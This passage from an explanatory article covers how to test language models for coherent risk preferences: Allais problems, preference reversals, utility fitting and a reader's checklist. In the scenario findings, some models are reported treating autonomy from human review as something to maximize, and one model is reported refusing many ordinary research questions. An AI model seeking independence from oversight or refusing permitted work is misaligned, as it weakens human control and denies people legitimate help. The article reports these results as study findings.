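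| Structural rewrites | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.860 |
| Semantic rewrites | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.907 |
| Option order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Response format | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.431 |

A higher figure means a less stable model. One sentence in the paper describes Opus 5 as much more stable than the other three models, but according to the numbers it is less stable. The other three hardly reacted to any of the changes.

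Mikaelson and colleagues also tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size versions, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model would get 9.49 if it chose the gamble over 9 sure tokens but took the sure option at 10, where the two are worth the same to it. A slightly cautious model would get the same figure, because any exponent between about 0.87 and 1 also puts the switch between 9 and 10.

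The researchers think that newer models are stable because they calculate expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. Results from older models provide some support, since those models were closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning before choosing, and both conditions make the calculation easier.

Stability can have other causes, though. In some realistic scenarios, a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models chose cautiously in these scenarios, and their choices barely changed when the wording did. The researchers suggest that a model is stable whenever a scenario gives it one obvious rule to follow, whether to maximize the expected amount or to avoid the disaster. A tester therefore can't tell from stable answers to a reworded Allais problem alone which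 rule the model followed.

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend. Across 13 realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund had to choose between a steady return and a coin flip that would give either a high or a low return. Opus 5 noted that the gamble had the higher expected return but turned it down because retirees could not easily recover from a shortfall. In another, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept a gamble with even chances of making 80 or 10 that way. Opus 5 took the 14 and wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated autonomy as a quantity to maximize. The later Opus 5.5 was even more cautious than Opus 5 and refused many of the questions.

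A model's choices can also depend on who receives the payoff. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI. Kimi K3 dropped from 9.60 for itself to 7.76 for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50 for every recipient. An Allais prompt should therefore name the same recipient in both questions, because the effect of changing the recipient could otherwise be mistaken for a violation.

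### Why even odds cannot test independence

Every gamble in the Rethink Priorities study has two equally likely outcomes, so the results say nothing direct about Allais. An agent can be perfectly neutral on all of them and still violate the axiom. Suppose it treats money at face value but replaces a probability p with the weight

w(p) = pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ),

where b is 0.6. This raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, as people often seem to do, but leaves 50% unchanged. The agent values a gamble at x times the weight on getting at least x, plus y − x times the weight on getting y.

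In the version of Allais's problem with a top prize of $1.15 million, S1 is worth $1 million to the agent and R1 is worth 0.940 + 0.211 × 0.15, or about $0.972 million, so the agent takes the safe option. In the second question, S2 is worth $0.222 million and R2 is worth $0.243 million, so it takes the gamble. The agent therefore shows the Allais pattern, even though it would appear risk-neutral on any number of coin-flip gambles.

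Anyone testing language models on the Allais problems needs evidence on how models weigh small and large probabilities. *Sparks of Rationality* estimated this for Qwen3-4B and found that, with reasoning on, the model used probabilities almost exactly as stated. This gives some support to the expected-value account, but it covers only one small model.

### What this means for recall

In a common-consequence problem, the gap in expected value is the same in both pairs, so a model that maximizes expected value cannot show the Allais pattern unless the options have equal expected value. This is true whether the numbers are famous or new. If GPT-5.6 Sol chose R1 and R2 on both a famous version and a disguised one, those choices would give no reason to think it had recognized either.

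For the same reason, consistent answers on new numbers do not show that the model understands independence, or that it has an attitude to risk beyond following the larger number. Even the habit of calculating has limits, since *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* found that recent models contradicted their own choices when asked to price the gambles.

When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a coin-flip gamble from $10 to $10 million, the four frontier models they tested became more cautious. The risk premium, which is the share of expected value a model would give up to avoid the gamble, reached about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every stake size. The researchers do not know whether the frontier models are reproducing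 a human pattern or have learned caution in later training.

These premiums are large enough to affect answers to Allais's questions. An agent with logarithmic utility over its winnings would give up 13.4% on the same gambles. Preferring S1 and S2 on the canonical problem takes almost exactly that much caution, since the threshold exponent of 0.06 is close to the logarithmic case. If the models were as cautious on this problem as on coin flips and counted only their winnings, Sonnet 5 would choose the safe options, GPT-5.6 Sol the risky ones, and Gemini and Opus 5 would be near the borderline. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it assumes that the models treat a 1% chance of nothing the same way as an even chance of a smaller prize.

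A change in answers caused by the stakes could look like recall. In the $1.15 million version, the threshold exponent is 0.68. If GPT-5.6 Sol's premium rises steadily with the logarithm of the stakes, it is about 7% at a million dollars, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 and the answers S1 and S2. With prizes of $100 and $115, the premium would be about 1%, the exponent about 0.9, and the answers R1 and R2. A tester who compared the two might conclude that the model had remembered something about the million-dollar version, when only the amount of money had changed.

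Opus 5, which often sets expected value aside, and models that calculate less readily, including older conversational ones, may well be recalling answers. Bini and colleagues found a trend toward human answers on textbook preference questions, whereas newer models moved toward expected value on the new items in the Rethink Priorities tests. This difference could arise because famous questions prompt models to recall human answers. But Bini and colleagues tested much older models, so changes in training could explain it equally well. Giving the old and new questions to the same current models would settle which explanation is right.

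## Judging a claim that a model has coherent preferences

A model has coherent preferences if one utility function fits its choices across different problems, settings and ways of asking. An Allais pair only tests whether two answers could come from the same utility function. A model can pass every pair in a test even though no single function fits all of its answers.

### Why passing each pair is not enough

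Suppose a model chooses S1 and S2 on the canonical problem. With u(0) set to zero, these answers imply that u($5 million) is less than 1.1 times u($1 million). Suppose the model then chooses R1 and R2 when the top prize is $1.15 million. These answers imply that u($1.15 million) is more than 1.1 times u($1 million). Each pair is consistent on its own, but together the four answers imply that $1.15 million has a higher utility than $5 million.

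A tester can look for such conflicts by treating the utility of every payoff as an unknown number. Each choice then becomes a linear inequality, and a standard program can check whether any set of utilities that increases with the payoff satisfies all of them. How hard the check is to pass depends on the questions. A model that answers at random, for example, passes a single pair half the time.

### Risk-neutral about money, cautious about medicine

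A model might take every gamble with a higher expected value when the payoffs are in dollars, but prefer the safe treatment when they are in years of life. It can still pass every Allais pair within each setting. These preferences can be coherent, because dollars and years of life are different goods, and a single utility function can rise in a straight line with dollars but level off with years of life.

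To find out whether the model is incoherent, the tester has to ask questions that connect money and years of life. Suppose the model values each year of life at $100,000, whether it is the first or the tenth. Four years are then worth $400,000, and a 50% chance of ten years is worth the same as a 50% chance of $1 million. If the model is risk-neutral about money, it should value that chance at $500,000 and take the gamble, so its answers conflict if it takes the four years. But if it still values four years at $400,000 and values ten years at only $700,000, the gamble is worth $350,000 and taking the four years is coherent.

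A difference in goods also can't justify a model's extra caution when only the label changes, as when a "medical" question is really about dollars paid into the same account as in the money question. Anyone claiming coherence should say in advance which outcomes count as the same, to avoid the redescription problem that Savage raised.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that people's attitudes to risk also vary between areas of life, so requiring a single attitude to all risks would set a stricter standard than people meet. Even so, coherent choices in one setting are weak evidence of coherence in another. When choosing between investment portfolios in that paper, 11 of the 12 models ranked at least 95% of the testable sets of three without a cycle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral vignettes each, and a single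 ranking of moral principles fitted the choices in only 36 of the 60 cases. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets.

### Checking choices without an answer key

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes basing tests of coherent preferences on representation theorems. A representation theorem shows that choices satisfy a list of axioms if and only if some well-defined objective, such as maximizing a utility function, could have produced them. The tester doesn't need to know the objective, because the theorem guarantees that one exists if the choices satisfy the axioms.

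The simplest of Andrews's three examples concerns probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. If it bets at those odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. The tester can detect the error without waiting to see whether it rains.

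Another example uses budgets. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys four apples and two pears. When the prices swap, it buys two apples and four pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the first purchase implies that the model prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite. No utility function that favors more fruit fits both purchases. The third example tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a model's investments under uncertainty. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

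Many classic theorems assume that the tester knows an agent's preferences between every possible pair of options. Andrews relies on versions for finite sets of choices, which also measure how far the choices are from passing. These checks are exact, so if a model passes, no other test of the same rationality standard can reject it on the same answers, though it could still fail on new questions. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on average in a 2023 budget study, which used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A model that always spends half its money on each good would score a perfect 1, because that rule maximizes a particular utility function.

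Two of Andrews's recommendations apply directly to Allais tests. The tester should give the model the same role throughout a batch of questions, because a cautious pension manager and a bold investor may have different preferences. The tester should also ask the same question in several wordings and count any conflict between the answers as a violation.

Andrews warns that coherence is not enough for good behavior, since a model can consistently pursue a terrible aim. In one study he discusses, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A more coherent model with those values would be worse, because it would apply them more reliably.

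### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A coherent agent should put a higher price on whichever of two gambles it prefers. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often don't. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the finding to experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who compared a high chance of a moderate prize with a low chance of a large one. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

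The choice-and-pricing experiment mentioned earlier tested for the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of this kind and eight control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, each model was asked in separate sessions which gamble it preferred and what selling price it would put on each. Three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions brought the total to 25,920 calls.

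If c is the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble and v is the share of price comparisons in which it prices that gamble higher, the inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

For example, if c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, the rate is 59%. Noise can produce some of this, but the rate cannot fall below |c − v|, here 45%, however the tester pairs the answers. The table gives the averages across the four models for the main prompt format.

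| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum that noise cannot explain | 34.2% | 27.1% |

All four models were more consistent at their highest reasoning setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least, with DeepSeek and Gemini in between. But most of the improvement was in the inconsistency that noise could explain. Total inconsistency fell by 17.7 points, while the minimum that noise can't explain fell by only 7.1. The models rarely contradicted themselves on the control pairs, so they could compare gambles when one was clearly better.

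The rates probably overstate the conflict, because the scoring treats prices within 25 cents of each other as tied and splits ties evenly. Some pairs had nearly equal expected values. In such a pair, a slightly cautious model could always choose the safer gamble and price the two almost identically. Those answers would be coherent, but they would count as 50% inconsistent, and the minimum would also be 50%.

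The models may also have learned the pattern from the literature on preference reversals, which is nearly as well known as the Allais paradox. Or choosing between gambles may draw attention to the probability of winning, while pricing them draws attention to the size of the prize. In either case, a high score on paired choices does not guarantee that the model has a single ranking of the gambles.

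Smaller changes in the question can also affect the preferences a model shows. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that make bookings for users, varied the prompt format for six models. The format changed how sharply they chose and the dollar values their choices implied, but not the direction of their preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, listing the portfolios compactly instead of in sentences cut the estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.0002, while the estimate for Gemma 4 stayed at about 0.0045.

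### The claim that coherence grows with scale

The best-known claim of coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or a national carbon tax. To the answers they fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ:

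probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved with model size. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% for the largest models. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on lotteries. They compared the utility that a model's choices implied for a lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, and the researchers concluded that larger models increasingly behave like expected utility maximizers.

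Models are unlikely to produce the basic rankings by recalling particular items. Textbooks don't compare kayaks with carbon taxes, and a model could hardly have memorized answers to thousands of such pairs. The rankings could still reflect general opinions in the training data. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training data explains why the utilities of larger models become more alike. Learned methods are more likely to affect choices between lotteries with stated probabilities, since "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" is a standard textbook gamble that can be answered by calculation.

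They argue that models do more than calculate, because the result also held for lotteries without stated probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning. But a model can produce this result without weighing probabilities. If it rates three candidates at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, every weighted average is between 0.60 and 0.70, so a model that gives anything labeled "Democrat" a score of about 0.65 will be close to the right answer.

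A declining average error on the lotteries is also not evidence that a model obeys independence. As with the coin-flip gambles discussed earlier, a model can do well at even odds and still distort small probabilities. The two gambles in each Allais pair are also very close in utility for anyone who prefers the safe options. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $5 million has a utility of 1, S1 can beat R1 by at most 0.01, and S2 can beat R2 by at most the same amount. An error slightly larger than 0.01 in the second pair is enough to produce the Allais pattern of S1 and R2.

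They also found that the larger models discounted future money more hyperbolically, as people do, which is in tension with the claim of growing coherence. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

### Adding more of what a model prefers

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenged the claim by extending some of the same outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome. A curve showing how often the model chooses each version passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

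On average, only 59.5% of curves passed, although the models almost always picked the better version when comparing two directly. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model did better than the largest. The table shows the models tested with reasoning both off and on. Its last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend across the seven versions.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Reliable trend, off | Reliable trend, on |
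|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more than size. But a flat curve also passes their test, so a model that rejects all seven versions in favor of the alternative gets full marks. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1% of curves but had a reliable trend on only 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one. Reasoning made reliable trends less common in all six models, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. A flat curve can be coherent, but it is weak evidence that a model has a detailed ranking. The failures are stronger evidence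 of incoherence, because the models contradicted an ordering that they accepted when asked directly.

A utility function that fits a model's choices well may not predict what the model does outside the choice task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices across seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for highly ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance.

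Work done under an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were capable of doing better. Promises of harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they did not ignore the promised outcomes altogether. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model outside those choices.

### A different independence axiom

A claim that models violate "independence" may refer to a different axiom from the one the Allais problems test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns adding an option rather than mixing gambles. Its researchers offered two portfolios, then added a third that was worse than both, and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

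Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means that the odds did not change. The formula is

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.122 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 15. That sounds dramatic, but a fall from 99.9% to 98.5% in the probability of choosing the preferred portfolio is enough. A low score can therefore mean that the model's confidence changed while its choice stayed the same.

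### A learned rule or a recalled answer

The hardest case is a model that learned the independence axiom from textbooks and now applies it correctly to problems it has never seen, because no rewritten problem can expose such a model.

One can reasonably call this contamination. The test was supposed to reveal how the model values risky outcomes, but it shows that the model knows what decision theorists recommend. That knowledge may have no effect when the model books flights or manages a budget, because those tasks don't look like pairs of gambles. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It told models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had the same value, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models adopted this preference even though it was irrelevant to their own choices. A model that adopts whatever preference a text describes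 might obey the independence axiom only because it was trained on texts that recommend doing so.

However, where a preference came from does not settle whether the model has it. People also learn their standards from others. Savage changed his answer because of a theoretical argument, and few would say that his new answer was not his real preference. Training can also give a model a preference that extends to new questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that after Llama 3.1 8B was trained toward a risk aversion of 0.0045, its choices on portfolios it had not seen implied a value of 0.0046.

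The matching rule also can't produce consistent answers by itself. If the two questions come in separate sessions, a model that sees only S2 and R2 can't look up what it chose before, so knowing that its answers should match doesn't determine which option to pick. It needs something else that leads it to the matching option each time, such as a calculation of expected value, a stable level of caution or a remembered pair of answers. If one utility function fits its answers across many unfamiliar problems with different switching points, a remembered pair is no longer a plausible explanation.

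Whether a learned rule counts as evidence depends on the claim. It supports the claim that a model will choose consistently among new gambles as well as anything else would, provided that the model also applies the rule outside test-like questions. It undermines the claim that coherent preferences emerge on their own as models grow, because larger models also learn more decision theory. A tester can measure how firmly a model follows the rule by telling it that most people choose S1 and R2, or by giving it Allais's argument for doing so. A model that switches immediately was probably following the prompt.

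Switching would not necessarily be irrational, though, since Allais thought a prudent person could choose S1 and R2. Andrews also thinks full expected utility may be too narrow a standard, because it rules out both disliking unknown odds and having needs that vary with circumstances. A model can fail an Allais test and still have stable preferences that fit a more permissive theory.

### A checklist for reading a published claim

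- Find out which axiom the study tested. Transitivity, the independence of irrelevant alternatives and Allais's independence axiom are different requirements.
- Check whether one utility function had to fit all the answers or each pair could pass separately.
- Work out how a random answerer, an expected-value calculator and a model that never changes its answer would score.
- Look for a goal in the prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* used its money-maximizing instruction for independence and continuity but not necessarily for completeness and transitivity, so its four scores are not directly comparable.
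- If the study covers several settings, look for questions that trade one good against another.
- See whether the result holds for prices as well as choices, and for other wordings and option orders.
- Ask whether the model could have learned the items, the usual answers or the rule, and whether that would matter for this particular claim.
- Treat "closer to expected utility" as a trend, and look for the size of the remaining errors.
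- Require separate evidence for any conclusion about what the model does outside the test or whether its aims are good.
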